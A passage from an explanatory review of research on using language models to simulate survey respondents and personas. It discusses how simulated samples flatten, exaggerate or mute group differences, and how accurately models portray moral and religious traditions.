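The first three samples all have the correct averages, but only the first resembles the real group. The second matches the real answers to each question exactly, but combines them in ways that no real person does. The third consists of moderates, though the real group has none. In the last sample, every simulated person is identical to a real one, but the people who answered 8 and 9 are missing.

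In the last pattern, which Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction, the simulated people stay close to some real people and leave others out. The coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1. When both measures are above 1, the model has invented profiles unlike those of anyone in the sample. Kumagae and Kaneko relate contraction to flattening and invented profiles to misportrayal, though the second comparison is looser because they collected no answers from outsiders.

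### How well six models covered Americans

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They divided the respondents into hundreds of overlapping groups, defined by up to eight attributes, and had each model simulate 100 people per group. For each simulated person, they asked the model one question at a time and showed it up to three of that person's earlier answers.

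The table compares the language models with two simple methods that use real survey answers. The first, independent draws, picks each answer at random in the proportions that real people gave, so a simulated person's answers are unrelated to each other. The second, a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions.

| | World Values Survey: coverage gap | World Values Survey: off-support ratio | Election Studies: coverage gap | Election Studies: off-support ratio |
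|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

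All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's opinions. Gemini, Gemma and Llama contracted on both surveys. The other three invented profiles on the Election Studies, but their off-support ratios on the World Values Survey were close to 1. Independent draws also scored 0.99 there, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a model's simulated people are realistic.

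The simple methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and tested them on the same people. Fitting them to different people from the same groups raised the copula's gap on the World Values Survey to 1.09, still well below any language model's. On the Election Studies, Llama 3.3 tied with independent draws. Both simple methods need a survey of the group, so they can't replace a language model when nobody has asked these questions, but they show how much information about people the simulated sample lacks.

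Part of the gap arose because the models gave answers in the wrong proportions. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers to match the real proportions on every question, the gaps on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent draws. The models had therefore captured some of the ways opinions go together, though less than the copula captures using a simple table of correlations.

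Stronger models usually had smaller gaps, but they beat independent draws on only one survey. On a smaller set of groups from the World Values Survey, the full GPT-5.4 had a gap of 1.20 and the nano version 1.27. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 1.24, slightly worse than Flash-Lite's 1.22. Independent draws had the smallest gap, at 1.16. On the Election Studies, both stronger models did better than the smaller ones, with gaps of 1.26 and 1.25, slightly below the 1.27 for independent draws. Both contracted more than the smaller models from the same companies, with off-support ratios between 0.69 and 0.84. Their simulated people were closer to some real person but left other real people without a counterpart.

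Showing the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, and two models then did clearly better than independent draws on one survey each. No setting reduced any model's gap to the copula's level. Simulating more people didn't close the gap either. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

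The measure deliberately focuses on people whom the sample represents badly. When it uses the median instead of the 95th percentile, Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemma and Llama do better than independent draws on the World Values Survey. These models may therefore be more useful for studying typical Americans than for finding unusual combinations of views. The study covers only the United States and fairly ordinary prompts.

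### Whether prediction itself is to blame

Defenders of simulation can reply that any method of predicting people's answers loses variety. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. They gave three open models 28 of each respondent's answers to a Taiwanese election survey, five demographic facts about the respondent, and the overall proportions of answers in the population. The models then predicted the respondent's answers to 14 other questions, and Ku and colleagues compared these predictions with those of two ordinary statistical predictors trained on about 960 other respondents.

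| Method | Answers predicted exactly | Standard deviation relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate method, but its predictions varied less than those of two of the language models. For the question of whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, the standard deviation of its predictions was only 20% of the real one, compared with 32–46% for the language models.

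Even a good predictor's answers would vary less than people's. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean answer of people with the same profile, which leaves out the disagreement among them. The standard deviation of such predictions is √R² times that of people's answers, where R² is the share of variance that the profiles explain. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the profiles explained 19.2% of the variance, so the best possible predictions from them would have had 44% of the real standard deviation. GPT-5.4 retained 24% in Singapore, which is what the best possible predictions would retain if the profiles explained about 6% of the variance. A low spread alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned little about a group.

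The reply has two weaknesses. First, silicon sampling treats each answer as a respondent's own, not as a best guess at what a respondent would say. Statisticians who fill gaps in a survey with predictions often add random variation for this reason. Second, a perfect predictor would lose the disagreement among people with the same profile, but it wouldn't exaggerate the differences between profiles. In Suchecki and Florès's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of that disagreement, but its profiles also produced more than three times as much variation as people's did, which prediction can't explain.

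More varied answers don't necessarily match individual people better, either. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, answers from two of the three language models varied more than people's. But on average the three models predicted only 23.3% of people's answers exactly, compared with 56.1% for the random forest.

### Uses that survive, and a decisive test

Uses that depend only on averages are the safest. For example, forecasting which message will work best in an experiment requires only the difference between two averages. Chuyao Wang thinks silicon sampling may also help with exploratory rankings of countries, if researchers have checked it question by question and have no surveys from comparable countries. The Singapore study supports using it to generate hypotheses and test survey wording, but not to make claims about what Singaporeans believe.

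The evidence doesn't support using simulated people to estimate how divided a group is or how many people hold an unpopular opinion, to sort customers into types, or to study how one belief relates to another. These uses depend on the disagreements and combinations of opinion that the simulated samples lose or distort.

A better test would start with a new survey whose questions and answers no model could have seen. Researchers would split the respondents at random into two halves and register the simulated answers before the results came out. One half would be the target, and the other would show how closely a real sample matches it on averages, spread, regression results and the coverage gap. Researchers should also compare the simulated sample with the predictions of a statistical method that uses no more human data than the model receives, such as one fitted to older surveys. If the simulated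 sample matched the target about as well as the second half did, and better than the statistical method did, that would be strong evidence of algorithmic fidelity for that population and subject.

The same survey could help separate the other two views. Researchers would also try the method Meister and colleagues propose, in which the model states probabilities and answers are drawn from them at random. They would have the model update these probabilities as each simulated person's answers accumulate. Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test this kind of method. If the coverage gap fell to nearly 1, the model must have learned how the group's members differ and failed only when it answered as one of them. If the gap stayed large, the model either hadn't learned these differences or couldn't state them.

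## Whether models exaggerate the differences between groups

Researchers can detect caricature on a survey scale by comparing the point gaps between group averages. Free text has no such scale, so they need another method for it.

### Measuring caricature in free text

Cheng and colleagues calculate their caricature scores in four steps:

1. The model writes comments on the topic as an unspecified "person", and comments as the persona with no topic given.
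2. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, learns to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. The researchers test it on comments it hasn't seen. If it does no better than guessing, the persona doesn't individuate, so it can't be a caricature.
3. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the persona's comments without a topic than in the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and the words for which the reverse is true. Each word gets an embedding, averaged over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words gives an axis, V, which points from the topic to the persona.
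4. They measure how closely comments line up with V by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

Write S for the persona's comments on the topic, T for the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and P for the persona's comments with no topic. Then

exaggeration = [cos(S, V) − cos(T, V)] ÷ [cos(P, V) − cos(T, V)].

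Suppose the topic comments score −0.2, the persona comments score 0.3, and the comments under test score 0.1. The comments under test score 0.3 higher than the topic comments, and the persona comments score 0.5 higher. The exaggeration is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the comments under test lie 60% of the way from the topic to the persona.

Cheng and colleagues used this method on GPT-4 with 15 personas, including the unspecified person. GPT-4 wrote forum comments on everyday topics from the how-to site WikiHow and debates from ProCon.org, each in a general and a specific version. The classifier did better than chance for every persona. The non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. When GPT-4 answered interview questions instead, an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five.

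General topics produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics produced more than controversial ones. Health scored highest, followed by philosophy and religion. When the researchers made the health topic progressively more specific, the scores fell. A broad topic may give the model little to write about, leading it to rely on the persona. The difference between uncontroversial and controversial topics was widest for the conservative and liberal personas. Their identity took up the most space when the topic was not political.

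Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, where Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas used more of the words that set a group's text apart. But a group's disadvantage doesn't fully explain how much models caricature it. The Asian and female personas had fairly low scores in Cheng and colleagues' study, which surprised the researchers.

The method uses no human answers, so it can't show whether real conservatives bring politics into a comment about health as often as GPT-4's simulated ones did. Political surveys record what members of each party think, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real people.

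### Why stereotypes exaggerate

People tend to judge a group by the traits that are more common in it than elsewhere, even if most members lack them. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but it seems typically Irish because fewer than 2% of people worldwide have it. Psychologists use this tendency to explain why people exaggerate group differences, and Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the explanation to language models in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*.

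The representativeness of an answer for Republicans, compared with Democrats, is

share of Republicans who give the answer ÷ share of Democrats who give it.

Suppose members of each party answer a question about health insurance on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance), and everyone chooses 1, 4 or 7.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Representativeness for Republicans |
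|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 7 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The middle answer is the most common in both parties, and the average is 3.1 for Democrats and 4.9 for Republicans. But 7 best distinguishes Republicans from Democrats. Someone who weighted each answer's share by its representativeness and rescaled the results to total 100% would believe that 75% of Republicans choose 7 and that the Republican average is 6.2. The same error would put the Democratic average at 1.8. The gap between the parties would seem to be 4.4 points when it is really 1.8. Such a belief has a kernel of truth, because it gets the direction of the difference right.

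Jeoung and colleagues measured the size of the error with a number, γ (gamma), defined by

predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average).

γ is 0 when the prediction is accurate, 1 when it overshoots by the whole distance between the parties, and negative when it puts Republicans too close to Democrats. In the example, γ is about 0.74.

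### Predictions about Democrats and Republicans

Jeoung and colleagues had six models predict the parties' answers to ten questions from the American National Election Studies. Respondents to that survey had also guessed where the parties stood, so the models' predictions can be compared with people's. The models then did the same for a questionnaire on moral foundations, which asks how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For this questionnaire, the researchers had 919 people's own answers but no human guesses about the parties. The table gives the average γ.

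| Who predicts | Political questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | no data |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |

On the political questions, all six models exaggerated, and on average they did so more than people did. On the moral questions, Llama 3 8B instead underestimated how much Republicans care about authority, loyalty and purity. It exaggerated Republicans' political positions, though, so underestimation is not simply a trait of certain models. These averages are also rough. Llama 3's γ on the moral questions, for example, had a standard deviation of 2.18, several times its average.

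Another weakness of the political result is that the survey asked people for their own positions, but asked for guesses about the position of the Democratic or Republican Party. A party's politicians may be further from the centre than its voters, so part of the apparent exaggeration may correctly describe the party. This problem affects both people's guesses and the models' predictions, so the finding that models exaggerate more than people do is more reliable than the finding that they exaggerate at all.

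The evidence for representativeness as the cause is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the most distinctive answers pulled the predictions towards them. The effect was in the expected direction for Democrats in all six models, but for Republicans it was in the opposite direction in Llama 2 and, very slightly, in GPT-4.

Warning a model about the error often helped. The researchers divided the highest representativeness of any answer in a model's predictions by the share of Republicans who really gave that answer. For the political questions, this figure was about 18 in the survey data and 115 for GPT-4. When the prompt first explained the heuristic, GPT-4's figure fell to 27, but Llama 3's rose from 11 to 17.

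### Gaps between simulated partisans

These models were describing parties from the outside. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report that models also exaggerate when they answer as party members. Each persona stated a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models answered three American surveys as these personas, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered one. In the table, 1 is the value for real people.

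| | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Share of variance that party explains | Correlation between unrelated issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.4–1.8 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 | 1.6–2.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.6–1.8 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 | 2.0–3.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.0–1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.0–1.1 |

The party averages moved apart, so this is caricature as well as flattening. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the two together made the gap between parties more than five times as large relative to the spread within them. However, GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, while the open models answered each question separately. That may have made its answers more consistent.

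The last column shows how closely opinions on different subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlate. Political scientists since Philip Converse in the 1960s have found that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged follow a party line across issues. Too many people in the simulated public followed a party line.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found still larger distortions on some questions. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

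Flattening alone can raise such a share, but Chen and colleagues also compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups, and the models made it two to four times too large. A company that used the models to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. More capable models did not do better.

Part of the typical excess may be a statistical artefact. The human shares came from the full surveys, whereas the models' shares came from about 100 respondents per question. If answers have nothing to do with group membership, dividing n people into k groups still produces an average share of

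(k − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

which is 6% for 100 people in seven groups. The median excess on the American questions was 3–10 percentage points, so chance could account for much of it. The same problem inflates the gap between the highest and lowest groups. It can't explain a rise from 10% to more than 60%.

Some models also exaggerate how much people associate with others who share their politics. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), three models generated social networks that overestimated Democratic voters' contact with Democrats and underestimated Republican voters' contact with Democrats. Larger models made much the same errors.

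### Simulated users of X

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied exaggeration in how people talk, which survey answers can't show. It looked at 1,186 real users of X, formerly Twitter, who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts that these users had replied to. In one version, the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it gave the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets.

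When the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning, most models wrote replies from across the political spectrum, whatever the score. Adding the user's tweets made the replies much more partisan. When DeepSeek played Republican users, the share of its replies supporting the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95%. For users whose tweets were politically neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

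A reply that matches a user's politics isn't necessarily a good imitation. Nudo and colleagues scored each user and each reply as −1 for Democratic, 0 for neutral or 1 for Republican, and calculated

consistency = 1 − (distance between the user's score and the reply's score) ÷ 2,

averaged over replies. Suppose half of a Republican's real replies support the party and half are neutral. That person's consistency is 0.75, while a simulated version that campaigns in every reply scores 1. With the past tweets in the prompt, the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were more consistent than the people they imitated. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' politics.

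The models' replies also overused markers of group identity, such as emojis and hashtags. About 87% of real replies had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, but over 49% of Mistral's replies included them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 up to 10–15 times as often. About 5% of real replies were toxic by an automatic measure. The Gemini models exceeded that rate when given a user's tweets, and nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt.

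Nudo and colleagues suggest that training gives extra weight to slogans and other striking political words. They didn't test this, and cross-entropy doesn't reward a model for using a word more often than people do. The prompt may have contributed to the overuse, since it told the model to reply according to a profile built from tweets about the election.

They also report that models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, although they distorted both. For example, the models overused political hashtags slightly more in Republican replies. The result depended on the prompt, however. When given only a user's leaning score, most models made Republican users less consistently partisan than the real ones.

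Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, also found that models portray the right less accurately. He gave open models the moral foundations questionnaire and compared their answers with those of real liberals and conservatives. The average squared error was 0.665 for liberal personas and 0.972 for conservative ones, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.8 and 1 point on a six-point scale. Münker interprets his results as a left-leaning bias. But squared error doesn't indicate direction, so a conservative persona could score badly because it is too extreme or because it sounds too much like a liberal. The results are therefore not evidence that models exaggerate conservatives more than liberals.

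### Musical tastes by age, class, gender and race

Politics is a special case because people write a great deal about how the parties differ. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied music instead in *Tastes without distinction*. They used 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 predict which of 17 genres each person liked. Each persona included the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country.

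Real respondents liked 24% of the genres on average, while the models' simulated respondents liked 40–46%. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of liking a genre, with the others held constant. The table gives some of the results for gender and race, in percentage points. Each simulated figure is the real difference plus the average error that Ma and colleagues estimated.

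| Difference in liking | Real people | Simulated people | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway, women minus men | 10.7 | 56.0 | Exaggerated |
| Pop, women minus men | 8.3 | 41.1 | Exaggerated |
| Country, women minus men | 5.4 | 0.8 | Muted |
| Hip-hop, women minus men | 1.5 | −1.6 | Reversed |
| Folk, White minus other | 9.9 | 48.3 | Exaggerated |
| Hip-hop, White minus other | −11.0 | −43.0 | Exaggerated |
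| Gospel, White minus other | −12.9 | −6.1 | Muted |
| Pop, White minus other | 7.5 | −16.5 | Reversed |
| Electronic, White minus other | 1.6 (not significant) | −13.6 | Invented |

The models also exaggerated some differences by age and income and understated others. Interest in alternative rock fell with age about twenty times as steeply among simulated people as among real ones, but the tendency of older people to like classic rock was less than half as strong in the simulation. The models matched the effect of age on liking country music almost exactly. Income had almost no relation to whether real people liked classical music, jazz or opera, but richer simulated people liked all three more. Ma and colleagues compare this pattern to the class divisions of the mid-twentieth century.

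They suggest that models learn what people write about music, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young, and don't learn the less familiar patterns that a representative survey finds. This explanation fits the results for gender well, since the models exaggerated women's liking for Broadway and pop and nearly erased their liking for country, which doesn't match the usual stereotype. It fits the results for gospel badly, because the models weakened the link between gospel and Black Americans even though that link is well known.

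### How much people exaggerate

Models learn from what people write, so people's beliefs about other groups are a useful comparison. Graham, Nosek and Haidt reported in 2012 that people exaggerate the moral differences between liberals and conservatives. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated their own environmental attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated the other party's.

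| | Own answers | The other party's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 |

The gap between the two estimates was 1.80 points, more than four times the real gap of 0.42. Nearly all of the error came from Democrats, who thought Republicans cared far less about the environment than they actually did. Republicans slightly underestimated Democrats' concern, which made the parties seem closer together. If beliefs like these are common in the text models learn from, they could help explain why models do worse with conservatives, but this evidence covers only one subject and a small sample.

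People also exaggerate the differences between groups. Whether a model is worse than people depends on the subject and on what the model replaces. A pollster who uses simulated partisans instead of a survey should compare the simulated answers with real partisans' answers, which the model exaggerates. A campaign that would otherwise rely on its staff's impression of the other side might still do better with the model.

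### When models mute differences

Some results show models understating the differences between groups. In each of two surveys in *Necessary for What?* (2026), the typical model's differences between groups were about a fifth as large as those among real respondents. For three in ten differences, a researcher with only the simulated answers would have concluded that the groups differed by less than 5 percentage points. The models did worse on attitudes than on people's circumstances. In three examples, they missed a difference between racial groups, reversed one between religious groups, and somewhat overstated one between income groups.

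This result need not contradict the studies of partisans, because a typical ratio can be low even when a model greatly exaggerates some differences. The median of a fifth also covers only differences that exist among real people, so it leaves out any that the models invented. In Ma and colleagues' estimates for the ten genres where men and women differed significantly, the median simulated difference was about 0.9 times the real one, which suggests slight muting. Yet for Broadway, pop and classical music, the simulated difference was about five times the real one. For race, the median simulated difference was about twice the real one.

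Models can also mute the differences between groups almost completely. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) describes experiments in which models that process both images and text answered as real participants. The tasks included subtitles split into lines at good or bad points. The personas reproduced none of seven real differences between groups of viewers, such as Spanish viewers having more difficulty with line breaks than English viewers. Claude Opus chose the well-split line in every trial, whichever participant it was playing.

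A strong default answer is probably the clearest cause of muting. If a share p of a simulated population says yes, the largest possible gap between two groups of equal size is

2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p.

About 96% of GPT-4.1's simulated people liked classic rock, so the gap between age groups could be at most 8 percentage points, which would help explain why it shrank. A high overall rate of liking may also explain the puzzling result for gospel, which 76–89% of simulated people liked, compared with 26% of real ones. GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans all gave the lowest answer on seven ethical questions, so groups could not differ on those questions.

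Where the default is weaker, models seem to exaggerate when the persona states an attribute that people commonly connect with the question, such as political ideology for a question about gender roles or being a woman for one about Broadway musicals. This agrees with Suchecki and Florès's finding that models rely most on the facts closest in meaning to the question. When the real difference is unfamiliar or contradicts a stereotype, the model has no such connection to exaggerate and may mute or reverse the difference. This could also explain why the models in *Necessary for What?* did better on circumstances, since a low income in a profile is obviously relevant to whether someone can pay their bills.

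Whether a model exaggerates group differences also depends on its training and the prompt. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models understated group differences on economic questions, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated them. In Nudo and colleagues' study, adding a user's tweets to the prompt caused models to shift from understating partisanship to overstating it.

Since one model can exaggerate, mute and reverse differences in a single survey, researchers can't correct its answers by shrinking every gap by the same factor. Halving the simulated differences in musical taste would reduce the gender gap for Broadway from 56 points to 28, still far above the real 10.7. It would also reduce the gap for country music from 0.8 points to 0.4, when the real one is 5.4. The difference for pop would stay reversed, with White people still appearing to like it less than others do.

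## How faithfully models speak for moral and religious traditions

Researchers can check a portrayal of Republicans or women against what Republicans or women say. Portrayals of traditions such as Catholicism, Buddhism or utilitarianism are harder to check, because members' views only partly determine what a tradition teaches. Its texts, teachers and arguments also matter, and members can misunderstand them.

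### Four standards of accuracy

An AI delegate is an AI agent that speaks, votes or negotiates for a person, group or moral view that is not taking part itself. A delegate for a tradition could try to match any of four things:

1. the tradition's authoritative texts
2. its present adherents
3. its best theorists
4. what adherents would hold on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and hearing the strongest arguments.

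A tradition's official teaching, its members' opinions, its theologians' arguments and the conclusions its members would reach on reflection can give different answers to the same practical question. Suppose a married Catholic couple with three children ask whether they may use the contraceptive pill because they couldn't cope with a fourth. Pope Paul VI's letter *Humanae Vitae* (1968) forbids it, though it allows couples with serious reasons to limit sex to infertile days. Most American Catholics tell pollsters that contraception is acceptable. Theologians who defend the ban argue that every sexual act must remain open to new life, while critics argue that it is enough for the marriage as a whole to be open to children. Most members of the commission that advised Paul VI favoured a change, but he rejected their advice. Nobody knows what Catholics would conclude on reflection, since some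 who now use the pill might be convinced by the case against it, and some who obey the ban might come to reject it.

| Standard | Answer to the couple | How to check a model |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | No, but they may use infertile days | Compare its answer with church documents |
| Present adherents | Yes, for most American Catholics | Survey Catholics |
| Best theorists | Disputed, with developed arguments on both sides | Have theologians grade its reasoning |
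| Adherents on reflection | Unknown | Have Catholics study and discuss the question, then survey them |

Whether a portrayal is faulty depends on whether it is judged against a tradition's teaching or its members' views. Suppose a model speaking as a Catholic is asked a question on which Catholics disagree, and it gives the church's answer, "no", in all 100 calls. It reports church teaching correctly but hides the disagreement among Catholics. The choice of standard should depend on what the model is used for. A model that votes on behalf of living Catholics should presumably match their views, including their disagreements, while one that puts the Catholic case in a debate needs the theorists' arguments. Matching living Catholics also requires deciding whose views to count, since weekly churchgoers may answer differently from people who were only baptised as Catholics, and Catholics in Boston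 may answer differently from those in Manila.

### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test on Econlib (2011) in which adherents of a view judge whether an outsider can pass as one of them. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Readers who can't tell the difference will pick the impostor about 17% of the time, so an impostor who gets about that share of the votes has passed.

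Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test to measure how well people understand their opponents, but it would also work with a model in the impostor's place. It has two advantages over a survey: members of the tradition judge the answers, and they can ask follow-up questions, which might expose a model that can state a tradition's conclusions but not its reasons.

The main weakness of the ideological Turing test is that judges may accept a familiar stereotype. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to argue as a liberal wrote that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He thought one reason was that he had used little aggressive rhetoric. If he was right, he would have scored better by sounding more like a caricature. This is one man's explanation, however, and the readers already knew he was a libertarian.

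The test also rewards typical answers. A candidate who always gives the most common view is hard to identify as an impostor, and a real Catholic with unusual opinions may be mistaken for one. A model that flattens the group can therefore pass this test, as it can Argyle and colleagues' version of the Turing test.

A pass may also mean little if the test is small. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes an ordinary Turing test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to give the model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they reached a verdict could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The judges were also trying to spot a machine rather than checking whether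 it had represented anyone's beliefs correctly.

### A model of one philosopher

The best-known test with expert judges covered a single philosopher, the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without discarding bad ones. They then showed people the five answers to a question and asked which was Dennett's.

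Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, readers of philosophy blogs 48%, and ordinary participants 24%. The researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. If we assume that an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, then the experts recognised it a share k of the time, where

k + (1 − k) ÷ 5 = 0.51,

so k is about 0.39. For ordinary participants, k is only 0.05. A Turing test with ordinary people as judges would therefore have shown very little about whether the model had Dennett's philosophy right.

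On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven experts chose one of the model's answers, that some existing robots already have beliefs. Five chose Dennett's, that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them.

Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers, defends the experts in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). For most of his career, Dennett argued that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as if it did, and by that standard even a chess computer has beliefs. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but only a small part of his work expressed this. His own answer reflected his later view and so differed from the model's, which matched his texts.

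If the standards can diverge within one philosopher's lifetime, they can diverge much further in a tradition with centuries of texts. Schwitzgebel describes a replica of a thinker as a snapshot or an average of what the person wrote over time. A developer could give recent writing more weight, but Schwitzgebel warns that relying too heavily on a small body of text can produce strange or unstable results. He also discusses his student Bhavya Sharma's argument that replicas become less faithful as they become more novel. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, and a very inventive one would lose what is distinctive about the thinker. A delegate can't avoid this problem, because it will face questions that the tradition's texts don't cover.

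Like other results from GPT-3, the Dennett study is now mainly of historical interest. Its method is also unusual. According to *Who are you?* (2026), most research on models of particular people has instead checked how closely the models' survey answers or choices in games match those of the people themselves.

### Leaving religion out

A model can also misrepresent a tradition by not mentioning it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) measures this with AllFaith, a benchmark of 150 questions about topics such as grief, infidelity, addiction and lying to friends. Most of the questions come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and none is explicitly about religion. The researchers put each question to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no persona or other instructions. Another model then checked whether each answer mentioned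 any religion, religious practice or religious leader. Only about 8% of answers did, even though a suggestion to meditate counted as a mention.

Wingate and colleagues compared how models mention religion with what people expect. They asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect a reference to religion in an answer to each of 343 questions. The average rating was close to 3 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and it varied little between categories of question. Across the questions, people's expectations and the models' behaviour correlated at only 0.257, so the models weren't mentioning religion mainly where people expected it.

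The benchmark probably makes the omission look worse than it is. Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models, so the 8% doesn't describe moral questions in general. People may also expect a reference to religion without wanting one. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years. Wingate and colleagues object that it didn't mention creation narratives, but a believer might well have wanted only the number. The judging may also have been too strict. GPT-5.4 advised someone who regretted past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, and still scored zero.

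Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as relevant to existential questions, such as what happens after death, but underuse it in practical advice on grief, marriage and addiction. If this is right, models present religion as a set of beliefs about the universe and leave out how people live by it. However, the paper's results section reports nearly the opposite, with higher scores for questions about grief and happiness than for questions about the meaning of life. The two passages may group the questions differently, but the paper doesn't reconcile them, so the low overall rate is better established than the contrast. The researchers work at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, all universities with religious affiliations, and at a foundation that helped to fund the work. They say they don't interpret the results as evidence of anti-religious bias.

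Omission is harder to notice than exaggeration. If a Catholic persona answers a question about a sore knee with a meditation on redemptive suffering, any reader can see that something is wrong. But if it responds to a question about a failing marriage by recommending a therapist and never mentions a priest, the advice looks sensible. Detecting the omission requires comparing the advice with what Catholics would say, so Cheng and colleagues' method for scoring caricature, which uses no human answers, could not detect it.

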